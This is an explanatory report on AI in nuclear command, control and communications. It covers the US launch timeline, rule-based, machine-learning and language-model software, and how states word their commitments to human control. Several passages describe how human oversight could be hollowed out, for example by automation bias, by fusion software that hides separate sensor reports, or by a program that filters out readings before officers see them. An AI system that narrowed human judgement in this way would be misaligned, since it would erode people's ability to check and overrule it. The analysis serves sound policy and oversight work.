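# Principles and technical rules for AI in nuclear command, control and communications

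## How nuclear command, control and communications work and where AI enters

Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, means the people, procedures and equipment that detect an attack, inform leaders, and carry their orders to nuclear forces. Every nuclear-armed state has some version of it, and the American version is the best documented. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025), a briefing paper for members of Congress, gives an estimate of 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. Many of them date from the Cold War. The United States is now replacing or upgrading large parts of the network, which the Congressional Budget Office expects to cost $154 billion from 2025 to 2034. Newer kinds of AI could enter the network during this work.

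NC3 has two competing duties. An order from the president must always reach the weapons, and nobody may ever use a weapon without such an order. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, calls the first duty positive control and the second negative control. The Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, a periodic statement of American nuclear policy, divides the daily work into five functions: detecting and characterising an attack, planning, bringing the president and advisers together to decide, passing on and executing the president's orders, and managing the forces.

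Leaders of several nuclear-armed states have said that humans, not AI, must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. That decision is part of one of the five functions and may take only a few minutes. Much of the software in NC3 runs before the decision, when it helps determine what the president is told, or after it, when an order is already being transmitted.

### One attack, minute by minute

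In *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (2019), Bruce Blair, a former launch officer for American land-based missiles, published a timetable of the US response to a Russian attack. It is an outsider's reconstruction, since the real procedures are secret. Blair counts the minutes from the launch of the Russian missiles.

Within one minute, an American satellite picks up the heat of a missile's exhaust. The satellite sends its data at once to several warning centres, including NORAD, the joint US–Canadian command that watches for air and missile attack, and Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which is responsible for American nuclear forces. By minute 4, the warning teams must rate their confidence that nuclear missiles are heading for North America as none, medium or high. If the rating is medium or high, officers notify the president between minutes 4 and 9 and dial in whichever advisers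 they can reach.

Hays describes a series of such calls, each with its own script. The first is for reviewing the warning data, a missile attack conference follows if the evidence grows stronger, and the last is for overseeing the sending of orders. At about minute 9, the STRATCOM commander briefs the president on the threat, the available responses and their consequences (mainly civilian deaths in Russia), and recommends a response. The other advisers listen unless the president asks for their views. Blair notes that some advisers have failed to join the call in time, both in exercises and in real events.

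Between minutes 10 and 15, ground radars detect the missiles in mid-flight, and computers update the predicted targets. The president deliberates from minute 10 to minute 17. A military aide who stays nearby carries the "football", a case that reportedly holds a book of prepared war plans. If time allows, the president can ask STRATCOM to draft an alternative. According to a companion Congressional Research Service paper on launch authority, neither the military nor Congress can overrule the president's order, though officers are required to obey only legal orders.

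Authentication takes about half a minute. The war room at the Pentagon challenges the president, who answers with codes from a card known as the "biscuit". This confirms the president's identity but does not check whether the warning was right. The war room then writes the launch order, which is half the length of a tweet and contains the chosen option, the time of launch, and codes to unlock the weapons and prove the order is genuine. By minute 20 the order has gone out to submarines, bombers and missile crews. It travels by several routes, including very low frequency radio from aircraft trailing long antennas, because those signals reach submerged submarines.

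The crews check the order against codes they already hold, and none of them can launch alone. According to *Launching Missiles*, from the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force, crews of the older Minuteman II heard an alarm, took down a coded message, verified it and unlocked a small red safe. The sequence took less than five minutes. In Blair's timetable, the American missiles leave their silos between minutes 22 and 27, and the first Russian warheads explode between minutes 27 and 30.

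Estimates of how much of this half hour the president has to decide vary. Blair's timetable leaves about seven minutes, and the Congressional Research Service reports that some analysts put it at under ten. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, allows two or three minutes at best. The estimates probably differ in what they count as decision time. In Blair's timetable, radar confirmation may come as late as minute 15 and the president must decide by minute 17, so a president who waits for the radar could have two minutes left, which is close to Lewis's figure. All of these estimates assume missiles fired from Russian soil. Missiles from submarines near the American coast could arrive in half the time, and on Blair's schedule the launch order would then go out after the first explosions.

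### Why the hurry, and why two kinds of sensor

The hurry comes from an option called launch under attack: firing American land-based missiles after enemy missiles have taken off but before they destroy their targets. Silos do not move, so an attacker knows where to aim, and a missile still in its silo when the warhead arrives is probably lost. The rest of the arsenal sets no such deadline. Blair has submarines starting to fire at minute 35 and bombers based in the United States releasing their weapons eight to twelve hours after the attack began. (Terms differ here. Hays calls a launch before impact "launch on tactical warning" and keeps "launch under attack" for a response after the first explosions. Lewis's wider usage is also that of the Congressional Research Service.)

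A president does not have to use the option. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War*, defenders of the present posture argue that American forces can absorb a first strike and still retaliate, and that a president would be unlikely to read ambiguous data as an all-out attack. Critics point to the false warnings of the Cold War and argue that a president without a prompt option would have to wait for better information. Congress was concerned enough to order a study of ways to lengthen the time for decision. Chambers, Warden and colleagues carried out that study, *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, at the Institute for Defense Analyses. Both sides can accept that a president is free to wait but has only those few minutes to decide if he or she wants to keep the option of launching the silo-based missiles.

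Because there is so little time, the main danger is an error in the warning data, and the main protection is to seek confirmation from a second, physically different sensor. In the United States this is called dual phenomenology, which the *Defense Primer* defines as drawing on "two independent information sources using different physical principles", such as infrared satellites, which detect heat, and radar, which detects reflected radio waves. Sunlight reflected off a cloud may look like a rocket plume to an infrared sensor, but radar will not show an object heading towards a target. If radar picks up a piece of space debris, the satellites will have no record of a launch.

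Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of the two sensors has a one in a thousand chance of falsely reporting an attack on a given day. If the errors are independent, the chance that both sensors do so is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. If the errors share a cause, the chance may be nearly as high as one in a thousand. That cause can lie outside the sensors, as in 1979, when a training tape put a false attack on NORAD's screens. Any program that combines the two data streams into one picture is downstream of both sensors and could also be a shared cause of error, which is why Hays wants fusion software to preserve the separate indications.

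Confirmation also takes time, because the radars detect nothing until about minute 10. By then the president is already on the phone. Hays says the satellites' report alone might be enough to wake the president.

### In the loop and on the loop

Officials discussing automation in nuclear command, control and communications regularly distinguish between a human *in the loop* and a human *on the loop*. With a human in the loop, the system cannot act until a person takes a positive step. With a human on the loop, the system acts unless a supervising person stops it. If that person does nothing because they are confused, asleep or cut off, only the system with a human on the loop will act.

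The American launch sequence has people in the loop at several points: the president must decide, the war room must send the order, and the crews must carry it out. An operator would be on the loop if a communications program moved traffic away from a jammed satellite while the operator watched and could cancel the change. Hays considers this kind of rerouting one of the promising uses of AI because people could not do it as quickly during an attack. Both terms describe a person's role at the moment a system acts, but not how that person came to believe that an attack was under way.

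### Three kinds of software

AI is already in nuclear command, but people who say so often mean automation that is decades old. In the 1950s, the American air defence network SAGE used large computers to process radar data. The ballistic missile radars that followed automatically filtered their cluttered returns, and by the 1970s warning satellites automatically recognised missile plumes by their infrared signatures. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) still describes existing early-warning systems as semi-automated.

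Much of this is *rule-based* software. Engineers write down the conditions (a heat source of this brightness, moving in this way, for this long) and the program applies them. The same input always gives the same output, and an investigator can trace a wrong answer to the rule that produced it. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025), a primer from the Institute for Security and Technology, says that planners have historically preferred such transparent and predictable systems for nuclear weapons.

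*Machine learning* replaces written rules with patterns that a program extracts from examples. It can find patterns that no engineer thought to specify, but it may perform badly when conditions no longer match the examples, so such systems often need retraining. This is a problem for missile warning because there are many recordings of test launches and space launches but none of a large nuclear attack.

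*Large language models*, the technology behind ChatGPT and Claude, are also learned models. They are trained on enormous amounts of text and can write, summarise and reason about almost any subject. Their output is open-ended, so testers cannot simply count correct and incorrect answers as they would for a program that answers "missile" or "no missile". The way a summary words or orders the options may itself sway the reader towards one of them.

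Expert risk ratings for AI at roughly the same stage of the chain differ, but they refer to different software and different uses of its output. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) records the views of 30 officials, academics and analysts who met in Washington that February. They counted early warning among the lower-stakes uses of AI, and they had in mind classic, rule-based programs that merge data streams. Hays puts automated threat assessment by "opaque or unverified models" in his highest risk class when it drives a decision to launch.

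### What is in use and what officials want

The Federation's workshop report describes fairly modest use of AI at present. The United States uses classic AI at several points in its nuclear forces, for instance to fuse data from different command centres for early warning, and is "likely exploring" machine learning. The workshop participants could not tell whether it is considering generative AI, which includes language models. Mishra and Reiner add narrow tools for monitoring, predictive maintenance (forecasting which part will fail) and operator training. Their most concrete example, based on a 2021 press report, is Pathfinder, a NORAD program that combines data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors that operators previously had to view in separate systems. Combining this data into a shared picture of the skies is a more limited task than judging whether a nuclear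 attack has begun.

Official ambitions go further. In March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then the head of STRATCOM, told the Senate that his command would use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making" and would keep a human in the loop. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025) reports that Cotton wanted AI for processing surveillance data, sharing information quickly with allies and supporting decisions. Mishra and Reiner contrast his statement with the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, which did not mention AI directly. Salem's *STRATCOM* reports that Cotton's successor, Admiral Richard Correll, also lists the integration of AI and autonomous systems among the Pentagon's current tasks, alongside the modernisation of NC3. Eurasia Review's *USSTRATCOM Commander* reports that Correll warned in August 2026 that adversaries' AI could speed up targeting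 and cyberattacks, leaving less time for decisions.

The uses that officials and analysts discuss are spread along the whole chain. The minutes below are Blair's.

| Minutes after launch | Step | Uses of AI under discussion | Discussed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | Detection and assessment | Combining sensor data; telling missiles from decoys, debris or sun glare | Hays; Saltini and colleagues |
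| 4–17 | Conference and choice of response | Simulating an adversary's reactions; pointing out options; re-ranking targets | Hays; Saltini and colleagues |
| 17–20 | Authentication and transmission | Verifying identities and signals; routing messages around jamming | Federation of American Scientists; Hays |
| 20–27 | Unlocking and launch by crews | Checking codes and weapon status for anomalies | Hays |
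| After impact | Taking stock | Estimating damage and which forces survive | Hays |
| Outside a crisis | Upkeep and training | Predicting equipment faults; war games | Federation of American Scientists |

A common argument for the first two rows is that faster and cleaner data would give the president more time. Hays accepts that this could happen if the systems are designed well. Several people at the Federation's workshop feared that quick analysis would instead encourage quick decisions and leave leaders with less time. Nobody has published a test that would settle the question. According to the workshop report, there are other ways to gain time, and no known American guidance compares AI with them.

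Sources disagree about how far the newer software has already been integrated. Saltini and colleagues think it "highly likely" that the integration of cutting-edge AI is under way. Part of their evidence is that OpenAI has agreed to let cleared researchers at the Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia laboratories test its models, and that Anthropic has a classified project with the Department of Energy to evaluate its own model in the nuclear domain. This evidence is weak because the laboratories do weapons research and do not run the warning and command network, and Anthropic says its project aims to find out how language models might increase or reduce nuclear dangers. The Federation's workshop found that much of the American system is too old to run modern AI. Hays wrote in January 2026 that the United States had made no explicit policy decision to put AI into the critical decision points of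 NC3.

A warning satellite must pass a formal certification before it can serve NC3. The certification is meant to show that the satellite will do exactly what its designers intended. The directives that govern the process are secret, so outsiders cannot check whether a machine-learning component has ever passed or what passing would require. The workshop found that no guidance exists, but the meeting was unclassified, so its finding may not account for secret guidance.

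Nearly all of this evidence is American. Saltini and colleagues describe how arrangements differ in other states. Russia, like the United States, has a vast network dating from the Cold War under a single decision-maker. China's network is simpler and has less old hardware, which could make new technology easier to install. India and Pakistan place authority in committees led by their prime ministers and keep their command centres close to the political capital. These descriptions do not show which AI tools those states use.

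There is at least some evidence of what Chinese military researchers fear. Al Bayan's *بكين تدق ناقوس الخطر.. «خوارزميات» واشنطن تزلزل الردع النووي*, an Arabic summary of a *New York Times* investigation that drew on more than a hundred Chinese studies, describes a worry that American AI could cut the time for a nuclear decision from between 15 and 30 minutes to 90 seconds or less. This figure reflects a fear about future American abilities, and nobody has measured it. It matters for planning because researchers at China's Academy of Military Sciences see it pushing Beijing towards launching on warning. A study from two Chinese military institutes describes a further risk that, in a crisis, China's own algorithms might amplify false data and lead commanders into a catastrophic choice.

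## What separates a declaratory principle from a technical rule

A *declaratory principle* is a general statement, made at a high political level, of what a state will or will not do. It does not specify systems, thresholds or tests. A *technical rule* names a system or function, states what it must or must not do, and provides a way to test compliance. The statement that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons is a principle. The table uses five questions to compare it with an invented rule for software that merges satellite and radar data.

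| Question | The human-control principle | An invented technical rule |
|---|---|---|
| Which system or function? | "The decision", with no list of systems | Software that merges satellite and radar data |
| What must it do or not do? | Leave "control" to humans | Show the warning officer each sensor's own report, unaltered |
| At what threshold? | None | Within two seconds, with at most one failure in 10,000 trials |
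| What test shows this? | None | Simulated attacks and false alarms, under an independent test office |
| Who answers for it? | The state in general | A named certifying officer |

The invented rule does not contain the word "control", but it serves the principle by keeping the two sensors' reports separate, as Hays recommends. It covers only a small part of the principle, since a state could follow it fully and still let a program choose the targets. Someone has to choose the many rules needed to put one principle into practice.

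Many texts fall between a declaratory principle and a technical rule. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) treats precision as a scale, on which a more precise rule leaves less room for reasonable interpretation. It also warns that a precise rule is not necessarily strict. Drivers who normally travel at 50 miles an hour may slow to 40 at a "drive slowly" sign, but a limit of 55 would not change their speed. Similarly, a rule that let warning software lose one sensor report in three would answer all five questions but give no protection.

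### Binding, precise and verifiable

Putting a vague leaders' statement into a treaty would not necessarily make it exact. Abbott and colleagues describe three properties of an international commitment that can vary independently. *Obligation* is the degree to which it legally binds a state, *precision* is how exactly it specifies the conduct it covers, and *delegation* is how much authority states give a third party, such as a court, to interpret and apply it.

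Article VI of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is binding but vague. It obliges the treaty's parties, including the United States, Russia and China, "to pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the nuclear arms race and on disarmament. It sets no deadline, no warhead limit and no test of good faith. Abbott and colleagues note that many treaty provisions are so general that nobody can meaningfully assess compliance. They also cite a US State Department manual, according to which vague wording without criteria for performance often reflects an intention not to be legally bound.

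By contrast, the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, an agreement on security and cooperation between 35 states on both sides of the Cold War divide, explicitly has no legal force, but some of its provisions are precise. Those on military exercises called on states to announce manoeuvres of more than 25,000 troops, normally at least 21 days ahead, and an officer can count troops and days. Other parts are much more general, which may be why Abbott and colleagues rate the Act's precision as high in one place and moderate in another. They put technical standards in the same class as the Act. No law compels anyone to follow such a standard, but people have a reason to do so if they expect others to.

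A technical rule must be testable, but that doesn't mean a rival can verify compliance. The tester may be an official of the same state with full access to the system, whereas verification in arms control means that the other side can check. The invented rule could bind every American contractor and set an exact limit on failures, and Moscow would still have no way of knowing whether the software met it. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, explains why. Satellites can detect a missile silo under construction, but an inspector cannot tell what a computer is doing without seeing the code that runs on it, and a determined state could disguise what the code is for. Compliance with a vague text can be easier to check, at least in part. For example, anyone can see whether the nuclear powers are holding disarmament talks, even if nobody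 can say what would count as good faith.

### Paying for detail now or later

Legal scholars have long debated a similar choice between a *rule*, such as "do not drive faster than 50 miles an hour", and a *standard*, such as "do not drive recklessly". The legislature decides beforehand which conduct breaks a rule, while a court usually decides afterwards, on the facts of each case, whether conduct falls short of a standard.

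Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, compared the costs of rules and standards. A rule typically costs more to create, because lawmakers have to settle its content in advance. A standard tends to cost more to use, because people have to work out what it requires before they act, and a judge has to work it out again afterwards. Kaplow added that people are more likely to comply with the law if they can find out cheaply what it requires, which favours rules.

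Let *C* be the extra work of writing a rule instead of a standard, *s* the work saved each time someone applies the rule, and *n* the number of times people apply it. The rule takes less work overall when *n* × *s* is greater than *C*. If a rule takes 1,000 more hours to write and saves two hours per use, it breaks even after 500 uses. Detailed rules therefore make sense for driving, which happens constantly, but a standard looks better for something that may never happen.

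No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so by that reckoning a vague principle about nuclear launch seems sensible, but only if someone will have time to interpret it when the moment comes. In Blair's timetable the president has about seven minutes, and nobody will spend them asking whether a list of options is compatible with "human control" if a program has already removed some of them. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* points out that launch on warning is only one scenario, and that in others leaders may have days or weeks. Advisers could then argue about the question, though they would still be relying on software that was already in place.

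The calculation also depends on having a court. American competition law rests on a very general ban on conspiracies "in restraint of trade", which works because judges have built up precedents about its meaning. Abbott and colleagues observe that most areas of international relations lack such institutions, so the states bound by a vague norm usually interpret it themselves. This is one reason why precision matters more between states than within them. The US–Soviet arms control treaties, for example, were binding and exact but gave almost no authority to any third party. Even a court with authority over nuclear weapons might be unable to build up precedents, because the first violation could lead to a nuclear war.

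If neither the president nor a court defines "human control", the people who build the system do. An engineer decides part of the definition years before any crisis by choosing what the president's advisers will see on a screen, and a procurement office confirms that choice by accepting the design. They have to apply the principle to every component, update and retrained model, so *n* is large, and the same reasoning that supported a vague text for the launch decision supports detailed rules for the design. Because they work in secret, a leader who endorsed the principle may not know how they have interpreted it.

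The leaders' own statement can still be short. Kaplow's later encyclopedia entry, *General Characteristics of Rules* (2012), distinguishes how detailed a legal command is from when someone supplies the detail. A one-sentence principle can work if officials supply the detail before the designers start.

### Three readers of one phrase

*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* describes an arrangement that technically satisfies the phrase "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". An automated chain with no people in it turns satellite and radar data into a high-confidence recommendation to the national leader. The leader makes the decision but has only the information the system has supplied. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should have led to doubt, makes the leader less likely to refuse. A government that wanted to forbid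 this arrangement, or knowingly allow it, would have to answer questions that the phrase leaves open.

A designer would need to know:

- Does "the decision" include assessing the warning and drafting the options, or only giving the order?
- May the program recommend one option, and may it leave others out?
- What must appear next to a recommendation? Each sensor's own report? The evidence against?
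- If the human does not respond, must the system wait?

The question about scope matters most because it determines which software the other questions apply to. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) find in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, a report from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, that states have not yet fully specified which actions must stay in human hands. They write that the meaning of NC3 also varies. In China it refers mainly to the software and applications of command-and-control systems, while the American definition covers the infrastructure for everything from situational awareness to force management. A designer without further instructions has an incentive to choose the narrowest reading, in which only the order to use nuclear weapons must stay in human hands, because it restricts the product least.

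An operator has other worries. A warning officer who has only minutes to rate an alarm, and who works with a program that has already reached its own verdict, might ask:

- Which of my actions counts as control? Is pressing "confirm" enough?
- What can I consult apart from this system, and do I have time?
- May I rate my confidence as "none" when the program reports an attack, and will my superiors back me if I do?
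- Can I switch it off, and what do I use instead?

The false alarm of 1979 shows why the officer needs a source outside the system. A realistic training tape contains the same data that a real attack would produce. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* argues that an AI combining all the sensor data would almost certainly have mistaken the 1979 tape for an attack. Someone had to look beyond the sensor data to recognise the mistake.

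Governments have discussed the operator's position in more detail for conventional autonomous weapons. According to a 2024 UN report on those talks, summarised by Su and colleagues, states considered that operators need sufficient information about the weapon and its surroundings, and the ability to exercise judgement, restrict the targets, area and duration, change the mission, and interrupt or deactivate the system. The list is a useful starting point, but most of its items have no obvious equivalent for a warning officer, who judges evidence rather than using a weapon.

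The inspector arrives last and needs something to measure:

- What record would show that a human exercised control on a given occasion?
- How many trials are enough, and how many should contain a planted error?
- How often must people catch the error?
- Does the approval lapse when engineers retrain the model?
- Who can refuse to certify the system, and who can overrule that person?

In a hypothetical test, an inspector runs 200 exercises in which the program wrongly reports an attack, and the crews accept the report in 180 of them. Someone was in the loop every time, but the crews caught only 10% of the errors. The inspector could neither pass nor fail this system based on the phrase "human control" alone. Someone with authority would have to decide what percentage of errors crews must catch, and defend that choice.

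### The case for deliberate vagueness

Abbott and colleagues say that vague treaty language is generally a deliberate choice and not the result of bad drafting. Abbott and Snidal (2000), in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, likewise argue that states often prefer arrangements that are less precise and less binding. For AI in nuclear command, the argument would run like this:

1. A shared statement on human control is of little use unless rival nuclear powers join it.
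2. Every added detail gives one of them a reason to refuse.
3. Exact answers would reveal how a state's command network works and where it is vulnerable.
4. AI changes faster than diplomats negotiate, so an exact text would soon be out of date.
5. States that have agreed on something general can add precision later.

Leaders should therefore agree on a general text now.

There is good evidence that detailed wording makes states less willing to support a commitment, although that evidence comes from talks on conventional weapons. Su and colleagues report that Russia considers any notion of "meaningful" control inappropriate, along with any discussion of forms and degrees of human involvement. Britain holds that the right involvement depends on the weapon and the circumstances, and the United States prefers to speak of human judgement. It is hard to think of a definition that all three would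 accept. General wording can also meet resistance. Officials from some non-nuclear states feared that a commitment to human control could make human decisions to use nuclear weapons seem legitimate. Because of such doubts, the United States dropped a sentence on the subject from the declaration on military AI it was leading when it sought other countries' backing in 2023.

Secrecy is a strong reason to keep some details out of a public text, such as the signal strength at which a sensor raises the alarm, but a weaker reason to withhold all of them. A government could disclose that its requirement covers warning software as well as launch orders, or that an independent office runs the tests, without helping an attacker much. Su and colleagues expect much of the detailed work to take place within each state and with its contractors, which would protect the secrets but leave rivals uncertain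 about the details.

The concern that a text will become outdated applies mainly to rules that name a technique. A ban on neural networks above a certain size would probably be obsolete within a few years. But a rule that no program may send a launch order without a positive human act would apply equally to the software of 1975 and to whatever replaces today's language models.

The record of adding precision later is mixed. The 1985 Vienna Convention on protecting the ozone layer was binding, but most of its commitments were general appeals. Two years later, the Montreal Protocol added precise and elaborate rules. Abbott and colleagues also mention that the whaling regime changed in substance without becoming much more or less legalised, and that the rules on exchange rates weakened when governments let their currencies float. The ozone case shows that a vague text can be a first step, but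 such a text does not oblige its signatories to add precise rules later.

### When identical words hide different machines

The most serious objection to vagueness is that it affects what rivals will believe about each other. Tianjiao Jiang, of Fudan University in Shanghai, raised this objection in one of a set of proposals published in September 2026. According to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, he called for a shared definition of "meaningful human control" so that the United States and China could not use the same words to justify different levels of machine autonomy.

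Suppose State A requires an officer to compare separate satellite and radar reports before anyone alerts the president, while State B has automated everything up to the recommendation. Both can truthfully declare that humans control the decision. In a crisis, this shared declaration gives A's leaders more reason to assume that B also has an officer who would catch a false alarm. If they do, they may take a risk that they would otherwise avoid, such as sending bombers close to B's border. If they later learned how B's system works, they could not accuse B of breaking its word.

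A defender of the vague text can reply that A and B had different systems before they signed anything. On any reading, the text also rules out a machine that orders a launch by itself, which would be useful if a government were ever tempted to build one. For now, though, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* finds no serious proposal to entrust a computer with the launch decision. The uses that governments are seriously considering fall outside this clear prohibition, and each state decides for itself how the text applies to them.

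The danger in the example is that A is wrong about B. The two states could reduce that danger by learning what each other means, without agreeing on a single definition. American and Chinese experts have tried this in an unofficial dialogue run by the Brookings Institution in Washington and the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) explains that each team wrote its own glossary. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US China AI dialogue* adds that the teams compared their definitions instead of looking for a minimal definition both could accept. Their first six terms included "autonomy and automation" and "human-machine interaction".

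This exchange would meet much of Jiang's objection while leaving the public sentence as general as rivals need it to be. It would work only if each government had definitions to exchange, and governments may not have them even for basic terms. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2026) reports that Chinese literature has no established definition of "loss of control" over AI. Chinese writers generally treat it as the opposite of control, so its meaning depends on a definition of control, which no one has yet supplied.

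## What states have committed themselves to, word by word

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said publicly that humans will stay in control of their nuclear weapons or of decisions about them. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* (July 2026), which collects these statements, calls them a "broad but loose consensus" and lists none from Israel or North Korea. The wording varies, so governments differ in how much of the process, from detecting an attack to launching missiles, they have promised to leave to people.

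The table gives the main texts in order of date. None of them is a treaty. "Scope" means what humans are supposed to control.

| Speaker | Date | Verb | Scope | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, Defence AI Strategy | June 2022 | "ensure" | British nuclear weapons ("human political control") | National strategy |
| France, Britain and the United States, working paper | August 2022 | "maintain" | Actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use | Joint policy statement |
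| United States, Nuclear Posture Review | October 2022 | "maintain" | The same, for the president's decisions to start and end nuclear use | National policy |
| Seoul summit, Blueprint for Action | 2024 | "crucial to maintain" | Same as the working paper | Non-binding; states endorse it individually |
| Biden and Xi, Lima | November 2024 | "affirmed the need to maintain" | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Leaders' political statement |
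| China, arms control white paper | November 2025 | "essential to ensure" | "All relevant weapons systems" | National policy paper |
| UN General Assembly, resolution 80/23 | December 2025 | "demands" | Nuclear command, control and communications systems | Non-binding; no nuclear-armed state in favour |
| India, Conference on Disarmament | February 2026 | "will remain" | Decisions regarding nuclear weapons | Official statement |
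| United States, report to the treaty review | May 2026 | "retain" | Informing and executing the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use | National report |
| Russia, report to the treaty review | 2026 | "ensures" | "The field of nuclear weapons" | National report |
| Trump and Xi, according to Bessent | November 2026 | "agreed" | Military decisions made using AI | Spoken account; no written text |
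| Parties to the nuclear ban treaty | December 2026 | "called on" | Nuclear weapons | Declaration by states without nuclear weapons |

When nuclear-armed states describe their own conduct, they say that they maintain, retain or ensure human control, or that it will remain. These verbs imply that the control already exists, so a government can make such a statement without changing any of its systems. Some of these states also call for new steps, but by other states. Britain encouraged other nuclear powers to make similar commitments, and Pakistan urges "all nuclear-weapon states" to endorse the principle.

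### Informing, executing and deciding

In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an American advisory body, recommended that key states affirm that "only human beings can authorize employment of nuclear weapons", wording that covers only the act of authorization.

In August 2022, the three Western nuclear powers went much further in a working paper for that year's review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). They promised to keep humans in control of, and involved in, "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on the use of nuclear weapons. Two months later, the Biden administration's Nuclear Posture Review used nearly the same wording, promising a human "in the loop" and referring to the president's decisions to "initiate and terminate" nuclear use.

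"Informing" is the most important word. It covers the warning teams' confidence rating and the STRATCOM commander's briefing, since both inform the decision and it would be hard to argue that either is not critical. "Executing" extends the commitment to the war room that sends the order and the crews who carry it out. The American text also covers the order to stop using nuclear weapons, which a sentence about the decision to *use* them does not clearly include.

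The formula's scope depends on who decides which actions are "critical". A program might discard readings it classifies as noise before any officer sees them. Its designer may consider this routine filtering, but in a false alarm those readings might have exposed the mistake.

"In the loop" is also an awkward term for warning systems. Under a 2012 Pentagon definition quoted by the Arms Control Association, a human is in the loop if the weapon needs an operator to select and authorise "specific targets". This makes sense for a missile crew, but a warning system does not engage targets, so the people and programs that inform the president would need a different definition.

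The longer formula spread beyond its three authors in 2024, when governments met in Seoul for a summit on the responsible use of military AI. Their Blueprint for Action repeated the working paper's sentence and called human control "especially crucial" in decisions about nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain, France and Pakistan endorsed the Blueprint. The next summit took place in Spain in 2026, but the Arms Control Association's July 2026 collection does not cite its outcome document, so the Blueprint is the latest summit text in that collection.

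On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The sentence does not mention informing or executing that decision.

The word "control" covers both on a broad reading, but on a narrow reading the sentence covers only the leader's choice. The public record slightly favours the narrow reading. By November 2024, the United States had used the longer formula in its own policy, in the working paper and in Seoul, but the joint sentence with China left it out, perhaps because Beijing did not want the rest. However, leaders' statements tend to be short, and Su and colleagues found that the two governments mean different things by NC3, which would have made a longer sentence harder to agree on.

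The choice of reading matters a great deal for Chinese systems and less for American ones, because Washington has its own, broader policy. In the Arms Control Association's collection, the Lima statement is the only Chinese one specifically about the use of nuclear weapons. The collection also quotes a passage from China's 2025 white paper that calls for humans to take "ultimate responsibility" and for control over "all relevant weapons systems". This wording may not cover warning radars, which are not weapons systems in the ordinary sense, and a leader can be responsible for a decision even if nobody checked the information behind it.

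In May 2026 the Trump administration restated the American policy in its report to the next NPT review. It promised to retain a human in the loop "for informing and executing" the president's decisions, without the earlier reference to all critical actions. The new wording could be wider, because nobody has to show that an action is critical. It could also be narrower, because one person somewhere in the process of informing the president might be enough. The Arms Control Association treats it as a reaffirmation of the existing policy, which is probably what the administration intended. (Congress, in a 2025 defence act, endorsed a variant that requires positive human actions in "execution" of the president's decisions.)

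### The other nuclear-armed states

In June 2022, before the joint working paper, Britain promised to maintain "human political control" of its nuclear weapons at all times, "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems". This wording allows for such use. "Political" suggests control by elected leaders, which would not include an officer who assesses a warning. Britain's fuller commitment is therefore in the joint paper. France simply referred back to that paper in its 2026 report to the NPT review.

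In its 2026 report, Russia states that human involvement and judgement "play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons", with strict oversight by the highest military and political leaders. The English is an unofficial machine translation, so "decisive" may not convey the exact meaning of the original. The "field" could include warning, planning and maintenance, but the sentence does not name any action that a machine may not perform.

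Russia has also explained why it avoids more exact terms. In a December 2024 comment to the UN on military AI, it accepted human control as an important constraint on weapons with AI and said that the human decision-maker bears responsibility for the use of force. But it objected to including "meaningful human control" and terms such as "predictability, reliability, traceability, explainability" in international agreements, on the grounds that international law does not clearly define them. Engineers would need several of these properties to test whether a system follows a principle.

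In February 2026, Indian Foreign Secretary Vikram Misri told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control". The plural makes this a little broader than the Lima wording, because decisions "regarding" nuclear weapons could include raising alert levels or moving warheads, though India did not say so in that sentence.

Pakistan supports "meaningful human control over nuclear weapons employment decisions", although Russia rejects the word "meaningful". It is less clear whether Pakistan has made a promise about its own arsenal. It described a commitment that "some states" had made and called on nuclear-weapon states to endorse it. Under the NPT, "nuclear-weapon states" covers only the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France, not Pakistan. Pakistan's endorsement of the Seoul Blueprint is better evidence of a promise,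 because that text is not limited to those five states.

Israel has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons, so it cannot easily publish a policy on who controls them. Israel's and North Korea's votes at the United Nations are the main evidence of their positions on an international text.

### Why no nuclear-armed state voted for the UN resolution

Mexico introduced a draft resolution on AI in nuclear command to the General Assembly's disarmament committee in October 2025. According to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025), Mexico's delegate said that consultations had begun in July and that the text would create no new mechanism and have no budgetary implications.

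The UN General Assembly adopted *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) on 1 December as resolution 80/23. Its preamble quotes the nuclear powers, attributing the Lima sentence to China and the United States and the longer formula to France and Britain. It does not mention that the United States had also signed up to the longer formula.

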